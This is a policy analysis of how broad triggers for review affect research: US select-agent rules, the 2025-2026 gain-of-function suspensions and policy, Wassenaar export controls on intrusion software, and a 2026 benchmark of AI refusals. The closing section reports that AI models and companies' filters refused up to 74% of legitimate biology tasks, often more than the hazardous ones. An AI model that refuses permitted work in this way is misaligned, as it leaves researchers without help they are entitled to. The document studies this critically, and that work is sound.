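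There is little recent evidence. Berger and colleagues point out that most published studies predate the 2012 changes. France adopted some of the strictest rules in the world, backed by judicial sanctions. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* suggests that, after more than a decade, the rules' long-term effect on research is worth evaluating.

### Tiers, exclusions and removals

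Part of the burden came from the final rule of 2005, which applied the same controls to every agent on the list. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) reports that the list grew from 46 agents at the start to 79 by 2008. One of them, since removed, was a fungus that lives in the soil of the American Southwest and causes valley fever. *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* (Wilkie) describes how a University of Arizona scientist had to stop studying a local epidemic of the disease while waiting for clearance.

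In 2009 the NSABB recommended shortening the select-agent list or dividing it by risk. The National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) proposed a standing committee of outside scientists to advise on the list's contents. After a 2010 executive order, officials cut the list to 66 agents and put 13 of them, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, in a top group called Tier 1.

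Tiering eased few of the rules for laboratories working with agents that stayed on the list. Tier 1 laboratories got new duties, including a third security barrier, continuous monitoring of staff and a police response within 15 minutes. The other laboratories avoided those additions but mostly kept their old obligations, and staff in both groups had to renew their FBI approval every three years instead of every five. Researchers whose agents were removed from the list benefited most.

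Exclusions help in a more targeted way by exempting the milder strains of several listed viruses, such as low-pathogenic bird flu and the West African type of monkeypox. A scientist can sometimes avoid the paperwork by using a weakened strain, but the results may not apply to the dangerous one.

Removing an agent has been harder than adding one. Wells and colleagues found that officials had changed Tier 1 only twice since its creation, both times to add something, and had published no criteria for taking an agent off the list. They argue that listing discourages the research on vaccines and treatments that might justify removing an agent. However, their own figures show that effective treatments exist for 57% of Tier 1 agents but only 6% of the others, so the strictest controls have not prevented treatments. The difference may be largely because Tier 1 contains more bacteria, many of which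 respond to ordinary antibiotics.

### How far the comparison with paper review goes

Most of the measured costs came from guarding physical material, so a capability-domain trigger would not impose them. The 5.7-fold increase in the cost of an anthrax paper would therefore be a poor forecast of such a trigger's effect, even if the laws had caused all of the increase.

Paper review would also burden researchers later than select-agent rules do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which looks to other industries for ways to govern AI systems before their release, notes that select-agent rules apply as soon as a laboratory possesses an agent, long before it has a product. Scientists therefore learn early whether they can do the work, whereas under paper review they would find out whether they could publish it only after doing it. This would be easier for researchers whose papers pass, but a student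 whose paper is refused could lose a year or more.

The federal DURC policies are a closer match, because they also relied on expert review. Berger and colleagues found that they cost most institutions little apart from staff time. Many already had a committee that could do the reviews, which took minimal to moderate time, although some researchers found them redundant or felt that the label stigmatised their work. One university's first reviews ran late because it disagreed with the NIH about which projects the policy covered. So the institutions that found the select-agent rules expensive coped fairly easily with expert review. But the DURC policies were narrow, and many of the machine learning groups that a "bio" label would cover may have no committee that could do the reviews.

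Breadth also changes how researchers can avoid the rules. A virologist who gave up SARS could study an unlisted virus instead. A "bio" trigger would cover every virus, so avoiding review would mean leaving biology. Almost no virologist would do that, but many machine learning researchers could do it fairly easily by testing a new method on materials or images instead of proteins. A modest delay might therefore drive more machine learning researchers out of biology than virologists out of virology.

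They would also have less reason to stay. Anthrax research grew despite strict rules because the government funded much more of it, and some of that money covered the cost of compliance. No proposal for reviewing machine learning papers includes a comparable increase in funding for computational biology.

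## What happened when US pathogen rules moved from a list to a broad definition?

In May 2025 a presidential order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", using a definition that could apply to almost any organism that causes disease. By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, about half of them on tuberculosis, and more than a year later it was still holding flagged projects. This is the closest thing to a real test of a broad trigger, although it applied to projects rather than papers, and flagged projects lost their funding while on hold.

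### Three viruses, then a longer list

The dispute goes back to the H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that officials called the virologist Michael Imperiale to Maryland to read the drafts, one of which a foreign government considered too risky to post or email. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the *New York Times* in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. So even a rule limited to three viruses stopped many projects that NIH was willing to fund after reviewing them.

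The pause ended that month, when the health department issued rules for deciding whether to fund such experiments. Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak.

The narrow definition also had critics who thought it missed too much. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, covers bat coronavirus experiments that NIH funded in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who then ran NIH's infectious-disease institute, testified that the experiments fell outside the definition used for the pause. Some of the hybrid viruses made there later proved more harmful in mice. Nobody has proved where the COVID-19 virus came from, but a funder that decides which of its own grants count as dangerous invites this kind of suspicion.

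Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that concern about the Wuhan studies helped prompt a new policy in May 2024. The policy sent more experiments to review but still relied mainly on lists. It covered all select agents and many other dangerous pathogens, with a separate category for pathogens that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had argued for tighter rules for over a decade, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, and gave it an A minus. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect.

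### The suspensions of 2025

The order replaced the 2012 policy's list of 15 agents with a judgement about consequences. According to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), it covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, if the research made the agent more harmful or transmissible, could have "significant societal consequences", and sought or achieved any of seven outcomes. These outcomes were nearly the same as the seven effects that formed the 2012 policy's other condition.

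NIH gave researchers little time to make that judgement. On 18 June it announced that it would suspend all projects meeting the definition, or terminate those in certain foreign countries, and would accept no requests for exceptions. Grantees had until 30 June to search their own projects for any NIH had missed. The University of Michigan (2025) told scientists who thought their work might qualify to complete a self-assessment or contact its biosafety staff by 25 June.

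NIH's infectious-disease institute, meanwhile, made its own list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post giving NIH's account. The director's office had asked the institute's staff to identify projects that might meet the definition. The staff did, but then shortened the list by removing projects they judged did not meet it. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH said the staff had no authority to clear projects because the coming White House policy would govern the final decisions.

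The fullest public account of what NIH suspended comes from Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist organisation that works on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. It cites press reports that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and that Memoli had flagged another 172 for potential suspension in a letter to the White House. The group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended, including nearly a dozen studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

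Tuberculosis was not on the 2012 list and has never been a select agent. It probably came up so often because of the outcome about resistance to treatment, which NIH cited for 12 of the 22 awards. Most of the 22 studies aimed to find genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. A common way to find such genes is to expose bacteria to a drug and examine the survivors, so a laboratory trying to defeat resistance may well produce resistant bacteria. ASM (2025), writing to NIH for 40 organisations, complained that the stop-work orders covered experiments standard in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years.

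NIH's position had some basis, given the earlier complaints about how it had classified its own grants. But its June notice had promised to suspend projects that met the definition, and its leaders then suspended projects that only might meet it. The institute's staff had first collected possible cases and then judged whether each one met the definition. NIH kept the list of possible cases but discarded the staff's judgements, and it stopped the research until someone else could judge the projects.

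Nobody has published an assessment of how many of the suspended projects were dangerous. If NIH's reviewers were right about the studies they had cleared, at least about a quarter of the suspended awards posed no serious hazard. If Treatment Action Group is right about all 22, the figure is at least about half. The reviewers' disagreement with their own leadership is stronger evidence than the view of Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research and is not neutral.

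The broad definition flagged far more work than the previous rules had sent to the top level of review. Within weeks of its June notice, NIH had suspended about 40 projects. It had referred only four to the health department since 2018, although lower-level review had kept that number down.

### Any biological agent

The permanent replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (dated 20 July 2026), describes itself as a shift from lists to a "risk-based approach".

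| Rule | Agents covered | What brings research under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | One of seven effects |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harm or airborne spread in mammals |
| 2024 policy | Longer lists, plus potential pandemic pathogens | Listed effects |
| Executive order, 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease | One of seven outcomes and significant societal consequences |
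| July 2026 policy | Any biological agent | One of seven outcomes and significant negative societal consequences |

The 2026 policy defines "biological agent" broadly, to include any microorganism, or any component of one, that can harm a living organism, spoil food or damage equipment. Read literally, the definition covers bread mould and viruses that infect only bacteria.

The seven outcomes are also slightly broader than before. The 2026 definition drops the 2012 exception for work with a clinical or agricultural reason to defeat immunity or a vaccine. The outcome about making hosts more susceptible now covers animals and plants, while the 2025 order mentioned only people. A footnote adds "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

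Nearly all the narrowing therefore depends on "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that strains the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Smaller harms in several sectors can add up to a significant one, and the harm can come from information as well as from an escaped organism. The policy sets no threshold, in patients or dollars, for when consequences become significant.

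The broad definition fixes some of the list's omissions. The 2012 list would have missed the 2001 mousepox experiment, which involved a biological agent and defeated a vaccine. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but the method might have worked on a virus that does, and a reviewer could reasonably count that as an information hazard.

No federal agency may fund DGOF, which is research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" an outcome and could have the required consequences. Research that "could potentially" produce an outcome with such consequences is *potential DGOF*, which an agency may fund after an outside review. The policy excludes outcomes that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no probability for "substantial" or for "non-trivial", its term for the lower standard.

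A study that exposes tuberculosis bacteria to a useful drug to learn how resistance develops would almost certainly produce some resistant bacteria, so it achieves one of the seven outcomes. If a reviewer thinks the new strain could cause a serious outbreak, the study looks like DGOF and can't receive federal money. If the reviewer thinks the strain would be no worse than the resistant ones already infecting people, the study may not even be potential DGOF. Reviewers should also weigh the possible benefit to new treatments, according to a footnote that doesn't specify how much benefit would be enough.

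### Attestations and penalties

The 2026 policy requires a lead scientist to decide, before applying for federal funding, whether a project is DGOF or potential DGOF, and to attest to the answer in writing. The scientist's institution must attest as well. If the project might qualify, the scientist and a committee of at least five people prepare a risk-benefit analysis before applying.

When an agency is considering funding a potential DGOF project, the scientist and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A single independent body for the whole government then makes a recommendation. Its target is 90 calendar days after receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable", or 30 days in an expedited case such as a public health emergency.

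The independent body may also audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which a scientist declares that a project does not qualify. If there were 10,000 of these in a year, auditing the full 25% at two hours each would take 5,000 hours, or the work of nearly three full-time reviewers.

A scientist or institution that makes a deliberately false attestation can lose existing federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The same penalty can apply to a failure to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research that arises unexpectedly, so even an honest mistake could lead to a loss of funding. A scientist who discovers mid-project that the work may be DGOF must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours.

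These penalties give scientists a strong reason to declare doubtful cases. Suppose a scientist cares only about time without funding. Declaring a project means a 90-day review, while failing to declare one that officials later call DGOF means five years without funding, about 20 times as long. She should then declare the project if she thinks there is more than about a 5% chance of receiving that penalty. This calculation assumes the maximum penalty and ignores the paperwork and the possibility that reviewers will refuse the project, which might both lead her to choose a different one. Whether she declares the project or avoids it, the definition is likely to affect more research than officials would call dangerous.

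The policy encourages but does not require journals to consider review procedures for manuscripts that describe potential DGOF. Scientists' risk plans can include telling a publisher about the research before submitting a manuscript.

### Do people who build models have to attest?

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, "unless it involves an entity of concern". This exception covers research in a country the government has listed as a concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. The policy applies if a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent designed by computer and the result would be DGOF or potential DGOF.

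The policy's text indicates that modellers cannot ignore it. It defines life sciences research to include "all disciplines, methodologies, and applications of biology", and names bioinformatics and the study of proteins among them. All lead scientists who apply for federal life-science funding must comply. Computational research is exempt from the prohibition but not from the paperwork, including the duty to attest. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) likewise describes an oversight framework for "all other life sciences research".

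A federally funded team that builds protein models should therefore expect to attest, and the answer will usually be a simple no. There is room for a narrower reading, because the policy states specifically when it "applies" to the results of computational research, which could imply that it otherwise doesn't. Agency guidance could settle the matter. On the more natural reading, the main cases look like this:

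| Project | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A university team with a federal life-science grant trains a protein model | The team attests, but the project needs no outside review |
| The same team works with a partner in a country of concern | No federal funding |
| The team plans to make and test viruses that its model designed | Reviewers treat it like other laboratory research |
| A company with no federal life-science funding trains the model | No duty to attest |

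A grant for general machine learning research is harder to classify. If the team tests its method on proteins for one thesis chapter, a strict administrator might call that life sciences research, since living organisms produce proteins. The policy doesn't state how much of a project must involve biology to qualify as life sciences research.

Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's biosecurity advisers were discussing software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational research that could lead to models directly enabling the design of a dangerous new agent. The 2026 policy contains no equivalent recommendation. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Developers of potentially dangerous models therefore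 have less specific advice about reviewing them than under the 2024 policy, even though ordinary protein modellers probably have more paperwork.

The attestation is the closest that US policy has come to a rule triggered by the label "bio". It covers the whole subject but requires just a written answer to a question, and only the projects that might qualify go on to expert review. This keeps the burden on an ordinary modeller low, provided the question is clear enough to answer quickly.

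### Supporters, critics and evidence

Supporters present the new policy as simpler and more accountable than the ones it replaced. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, describes it as one clear standard in place of several complex and subjective policies, and says it is not intended to impede basic research or its publication. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has argued that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who had long wanted to end federal funding for gain-of-function research, welcomed the 2025 suspensions, according to Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

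Critics mainly dispute the claim that the rules are clear. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but says the definitions are broad, the penalty is high, and the line between DGOF and potential DGOF is ambiguous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

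Lipsitch's reaction is more telling because he has spent years asking for stricter rules. He cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that possible implementations of the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, was harsher, telling Reardon she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on" anything related to infectious disease.

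Gronvall's statement about intent is an opinion, and the chilling effect is still a prediction. The suspensions are well documented and stopped work that many specialists considered safe. But there are no figures on how many scientists have left the field, dropped projects before applying, or published fewer papers because of the order. ASM warned in a 2025 letter that NIH's actions "threaten to drive researchers out" but gave no examples. Nor has anyone shown that the suspensions prevented an accident or a misuse.

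The order's effects will be hard to separate from those of other changes. The Becker's Hospital Review article *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025, though judges later ordered some of the cuts reversed. A fall in tuberculosis papers could come from the order or from these terminations.

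Researchers also have no obvious control group like *Klebsiella*, which served as one for the select-agent rules, because a definition that covers any biological agent leaves no similar organism outside it. They could instead compare projects that NIH suspended with similar ones it left alone, but they would need the full list of flagged projects.

### Guidance and paused projects in December 2026

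Accounts of the policy's deadlines differ partly because the policy gives agencies two. Its opening section allows departments 180 days to issue implementation guidance, but its section on implementation allows funding agencies only 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. NIH and CIDRAP both use the shorter period. Counting from 20 July, the dates are:

| Step | Time allowed | Deadline |
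|---|---|---|
| Agencies establish the independent review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
| Funding agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Departments issue their own implementation guidance | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |
| Institutions set up committees and name a contact | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

It is unclear whether NIH met the November deadline. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page stated that all research flagged as potential DGOF was still paused. The training company CITI Program advertised its 28 September webinar, *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), as taking place before agencies had issued guidance. In late November, the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page explained the rules to staff using the White House definitions, gave an email address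 for questions, and did not mention any NIH guidance.

The flagged projects are therefore probably still paused in December 2026, about 17 months after the suspensions became public, although NIH may have released some of them individually. Issuing the guidance would not restart the rest immediately, because under NIH's July notice the general suspension ends only once the independent body is also in place, and each flagged project then goes through the new process. If the body had received a tuberculosis project's documents on 17 November and took its full 90 days, the scientists would get a recommendation in mid-February 2027.

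## What did broad export controls on hacking tools do to security research?

In a handful of documented cases, broad export controls led researchers or companies to hold back security work. Predictions that this would happen were far more common. The controls came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 at the time) that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. Each member controls exports of the listed items under its own law. In 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software" to its list. The United States never put the original wording into force, so most of the evidence about its actual effects comes from other countries.

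### What the 2013 entry covered

Kevin Wolf, then head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, told a congressional hearing in January 2016 that another member state had proposed the entry in 2012 and that it was aimed at commercial hacking software (U.S. House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2017). His examples were products from Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma (the maker of FinFisher) in Germany, and Vupen in France.

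The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) sets out the two parts of the definition. First, the software must be designed or modified to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protections such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't affect the rest of the computer. Second, the software must either extract or change data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program" to run instructions from outside the program.

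Spyware does both of these things, but so do many *exploits*, pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. A researcher who wants to convince a phone manufacturer that a flaw is serious may write an exploit that gets past the phone's defences and opens the calculator. This harmless demonstration fits the definition just as FinFisher does, because the definition doesn't depend on who runs the code or whether the phone's owner agreed.

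The entry controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical information required to develop such software. It did not control intrusion software itself. Wolf explained that many people unknowingly have malware on their phones, and the members did not want to make them all liable. Penetration-testing tools, which companies use to find weak points by attacking their own networks, often fell under the control on products. Exploit research and many vulnerability reports fell under the control on technical information, because a good report explains how to trigger a flaw and get around the defences. Commerce acknowledged much of this in its proposed rule, which listed penetration-testing products and proprietary vulnerability research as examples of what it would cover.

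### The American proposal of 2015

The US Commerce Department normally publishes changes to the Wassenaar lists as final rules. This time its officials worried that the wording covered more than they had realised, so on 20 May 2015 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposal and asked for comments. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. By default, officials would have refused licences for anything that contained or supported a "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about and that researchers therefore most need to report.

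Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technical information to a foreign colleague inside the United States counts as exporting it. Four members of Congress objected that EU countries had not applied such a rule to intrusion software, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal*.

The public docket shows 264 comments, which Wolf described as generally negative. BIS later put the total at almost 300 and summarized three main objections in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, many expected a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and many thought the control on technical information could cripple legitimate research.

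Symantec, which sells security software, told Congress that it needed fewer than a dozen export licences at the time and expected to need at least 1,000 more. It said an application took six months on average to prepare, while BIS estimated that submitting one took 58 minutes. The two estimates presumably cover different work, since a company's lawyers must determine how a product is legally classified before anyone can fill in the form.

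VMware, another software company, described a flaw found by a researcher in Poland who worked for a Dutch firm. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the patch were in India. VMware estimated that sharing the sample exploit would have required four licences between countries and several more for foreign staff in its American offices. The estimate was rough because it included a licence from the United States to Canada, which the proposal exempted, and omitted India, which was not exempt. The controls would also have covered the explanation that usually comes with an exploit, but not the exploit itself. Even so, a single bug report would have needed several licences while attackers might already be using the flaw.

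Symantec, VMware and Microsoft asked the government to renegotiate the entry, and 125 members of Congress had raised similar concerns with the national security adviser. Commerce dropped the proposal, and US negotiators went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017.

### Exemptions for purpose and recipient

The members agreed three significant changes in December 2017:

- The entry on tools now covers "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of the vaguer "operation" and "communication".
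- The control on technical information no longer applies to information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- Products that only provide ordinary software updates are outside the entry.

Security specialists had disliked the original entry, and Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, gave them the good news in the headline. (A botnet is a network of hijacked computers.)

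None of these changes altered the definition of intrusion software, so the calculator demonstration still meets it. The exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. Vulnerability disclosure, for example, means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that it gets fixed.

BIS published a new US rule in October 2021. According to Mayer Brown's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022), it took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS revised it that May. The rule added a licence exception, which under certain conditions lets exporters send controlled items without applying for a licence. The table gives a simplified version of the conditions in force in August 2026, taken from the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

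| Recipient | Can the exporter use the exception? |
|---|---|
| A company or person in most countries | Yes |
| A company or person in a country of national-security concern or under a US arms embargo | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is, for example, a bank, a hospital or a US subsidiary |
| A government body in a country on any of five US lists of concern | Almost never |
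| Anyone in a country under the strictest US trade restrictions | No |
| Anyone, if the exporter has reason to know of a planned use on a system without its owner's permission | No |

BIS expected the new rule to produce 170 extra licence applications a year across the country, taking 84 hours in total. Symantec alone had predicted at least 1,000 under the 2015 proposal. Neither figure is very reliable, because Symantec was lobbying against that proposal and BIS's figure relies partly on assumed percentages of trade data and leaves out legal work. But the exception probably accounts for much of the difference. BIS estimated that, in the newly created categories, about 1,010 shipments a year would qualify for the exception and only 50 would need a licence.

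The exemptions still leave some awkward cases, which BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) discusses. Software developers, network administrators and organisers of bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) can count as people responsible for fixing a flaw, but a researcher who is merely interested in it does not. Someone who trains a partner company's security staff in a country of concern may need a licence if local officials also attend, so the trainer has to know who will be there.

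### Documented cases and predictions

The best-known case is HP's withdrawal from the November 2015 Mobile Pwn2Own contest in Tokyo. Researchers at Mobile Pwn2Own win money by breaking into popular phones, and HP's Zero Day Initiative had bought the flaws they used and passed the details straight to the manufacturers. HP's threat-research manager, Jewel Timpe, told Threatpost that the company saw no easy way to get export licences in real time, as the contest required. The organiser, Ruiu, called the withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new export-control wording (*PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, 2015). HP had reportedly spent over $1 million on legal advice, a figure that Ruiu repeated but Timpe would not confirm.

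The damage seems to have been temporary. Ruiu planned to run the contest with a new sponsor, and HP still expected to attend the next one in Vancouver, because Canada's rules were clearer than Japan's. By October 2017 the Zero Day Initiative, by then owned by Trend Micro, was back in Tokyo. Childs (2017), in *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*, promised the largest mobile edition yet, with more than $500,000 available. The December 2017 exemptions did not yet exist, so the organisers had either found a way to work under the old wording or accepted the risk.

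The other well-documented case involved Grant Willcox, a British undergraduate at Northumbria University. For a dissertation, Willcox wrote three exploits against EMET, a free Microsoft tool that makes software harder to attack, and one defeated all of its protections. The version published in 2015 omitted the exploits. Willcox blamed both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the university's ethics board, according to The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015).

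The export rules were probably a smaller obstacle than the board. Threatpost reported that releasing the exploits publicly would not have broken the rules, but the board prohibited it, and Willcox feared losing the degree. Willcox also thought the board might have made the same decision even if it had read the official guidance in time. The case still fits the definition of a chilling effect, because uncertainty about the rules helped suppress work that they allowed.

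Evidence of other losses is weaker. Symantec testified that it was delaying a product in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do, and that other, unnamed US companies were pulling back from international research. Vupen, one of the intended targets of the controls, announced in late 2014 that it was closing its French operations and moving to Singapore, which is not a Wassenaar member, though the controls may not have caused the move.

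Most of the remaining claims are forecasts. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) predicted extensive harm to research and defensive software. *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015) argues that governments could chill research just by having the power to control it, even if they never used that power. This is plausible but hard to test, because there would be no license refusals to count if the power were never used.

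VMware predicted at a hearing that small research firms would stop reporting flaws or would sell them on the underground market. It also said that over half of the vulnerabilities reported to it in 2015 came from Wassenaar countries. Vann Van Diepen, a State Department official, told the same hearing that most other Wassenaar members had already applied the control for more than a year "without apparent controversy". Together, these statements suggest that researchers subject to the control were still reporting flaws. But VMware's figure may include reports from Americans, to whom the control did not yet apply.

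Van Diepen's description was somewhat too favorable, since the HP and Willcox cases arose in Japan and Britain, which were both applying the control. Two cases are few for a rule that dozens of countries had adopted, but others may have gone unreported because researchers who quietly drop a project have no reason to announce it. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers before and after the controls began. Comparing vulnerability reports from early adopters with those from the United States, which began applying the control years later, would be a better test than counting anecdotes.

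### Did the exemptions protect the original aim?

Some critics of the wording still wanted controls on spyware. In joint comments on the American proposal, the digital-rights group EFF (2015) and its co-signatories described evidence that exported surveillance technology had helped repressive governments abuse human rights, and proposed ways to narrow the rule to spare security research. Bratus and colleagues also offered a different definition that they thought would still protect dissidents.

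On paper, the narrowed US rule still covers the kind of sale that prompted the controls. A company that sells a spyware control system to the police in a country of concern needs a licence, because the buyer is a government body. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure doesn't apply, because the police aren't trying to fix the phones. Even a sale to a friendly government needs a licence if the seller has reason to know that officers will use the system, as spyware is usually used, on phones without their owners' permission.

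Exploits are a bigger gap, because BIS confirms that even unpublished ones are outside these entries, though separate munitions rules may cover military ones. Vupen, one of the three companies that Wolf named, was an exploit vendor, so the entries may never have covered much of what it sold. The 2013 entry was therefore over-inclusive for bug reports and probably under-inclusive for Vupen.

Critics also doubted that licensing could keep hacking tools from repressive governments. At the hearing, Representative Cedric Richmond summarised the common objection that these governments might buy from criminals, who don't apply for licences. It is unclear how many spyware sales the controls have stopped. EFF's comments came two years before the 2017 changes, so they can't show whether opponents of spyware exports are satisfied with the exemptions.

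### Private disclosure and public papers

US export rules generally don't apply to published research. The eCFR section *Published* exempts unclassified technical information and most software once anyone can get it without restriction. It also exempts manuscripts that authors send to editors, reviewers or conference organisers for publication. A machine learning paper on finding software flaws would normally be exempt once submitted.

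A researcher who privately explains a flaw to one foreign company may have to check the export rules, while one who posts the same explanation publicly does not. Paper review would do almost the reverse, because it would burden only the public post. HP's trouble with licences for private transfers is therefore a poor guide to what a "cyber" trigger would do. Willcox's experience is closer, because a university committee blocked a publication that the export rules allowed, and a committee applying a vague label could easily be just as cautious.

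A "cyber" label would cover more research than the 2013 Wassenaar definition did. That definition didn't cover most malware classifiers and patching systems, because they don't defeat a computer's defences, but the label would flag them. The consequences would be milder, since a flagged paper would need a review rather than an export licence.

The 2017 exemptions can't simply be copied into a rule for papers, because authors can't limit a published paper's readers to defenders. But a review rule could treat authors more leniently if they had told the manufacturer about a flaw and waited for a patch before submitting. It could also let them publish the paper while giving the working exploit only to people who need it for defence. The same approach would sometimes work in biology, as it did when developers updated DNA-screening software after researchers found it could miss AI-redesigned proteins.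 Many biological hazards, however, have no patch for authors to wait for.

The exemptions came four years after the original entry, and the US rule took effect more than four years after that. The public comment period that exposed the problems with the original wording lasted two months.

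## How often do AI companies' safeguards stop legitimate biology and security work?

AI companies' safeguards apply to what people ask a model to do, not to what they publish. In a July 2026 test, the safeguards stopped between 7% and 74% of ordinary biology tasks, depending on the model, and most models refused more of the ordinary tasks than of the dangerous ones.

A company's filter both flags a request and decides what happens to it, usually within seconds and without an expert looking at it. In paper review, a person would decide what happens to a flagged paper. The evidence from companies' filters is therefore relevant to paper review only in showing how well software can tell hazardous work from ordinary work in the same field. A conference that used software to choose papers for review would face much the same problem.

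### Ordinary tasks and hidden hazards

The July test is *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks for AI agents, models that can open files and run software. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research, and many contain alarming words. In one, the agent is asked to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenoms. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional, and each has a hazard hidden in the attached data. In one, the agent is asked to help produce and purify an unnamed protein, and has to analyse the sequence to discover that it is a toxin.

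The study paired ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with different agent software, making 16 combinations, and ran each combination three times per task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. About 10% of the runs produced no usable result, and the study counted these as not blocked, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

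Most refusals came from a separate filter that the company runs alongside the model. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter stopped 40% of Routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Models that refused many Routine tasks also refused many Red-Team tasks (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the filters mostly reacted to the wording of a request.

For nearly every combination, recall was lower than the false-positive rate, so a refusal in this test was slight evidence that the task was not hazardous.

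The wording of the tasks explains some of that. Wintermute and colleagues included Routine tasks with words like "pathogen" and kept obvious warning words out of the Red-Team tasks. A random sample of biologists' requests would contain fewer alarming words, and a real attacker might be less careful to avoid them. Wintermute and colleagues don't consider the Routine tasks perfectly safe. They argue only that refusing these tasks is stricter than journals were when they published the methods. LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, makes software for biologists and would presumably benefit from fewer refusals.

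The Routine results are more useful for paper review because the tasks resemble what researchers publish. Software would probably screen papers better than the Red-Team results suggest, since most authors say plainly what their model does.

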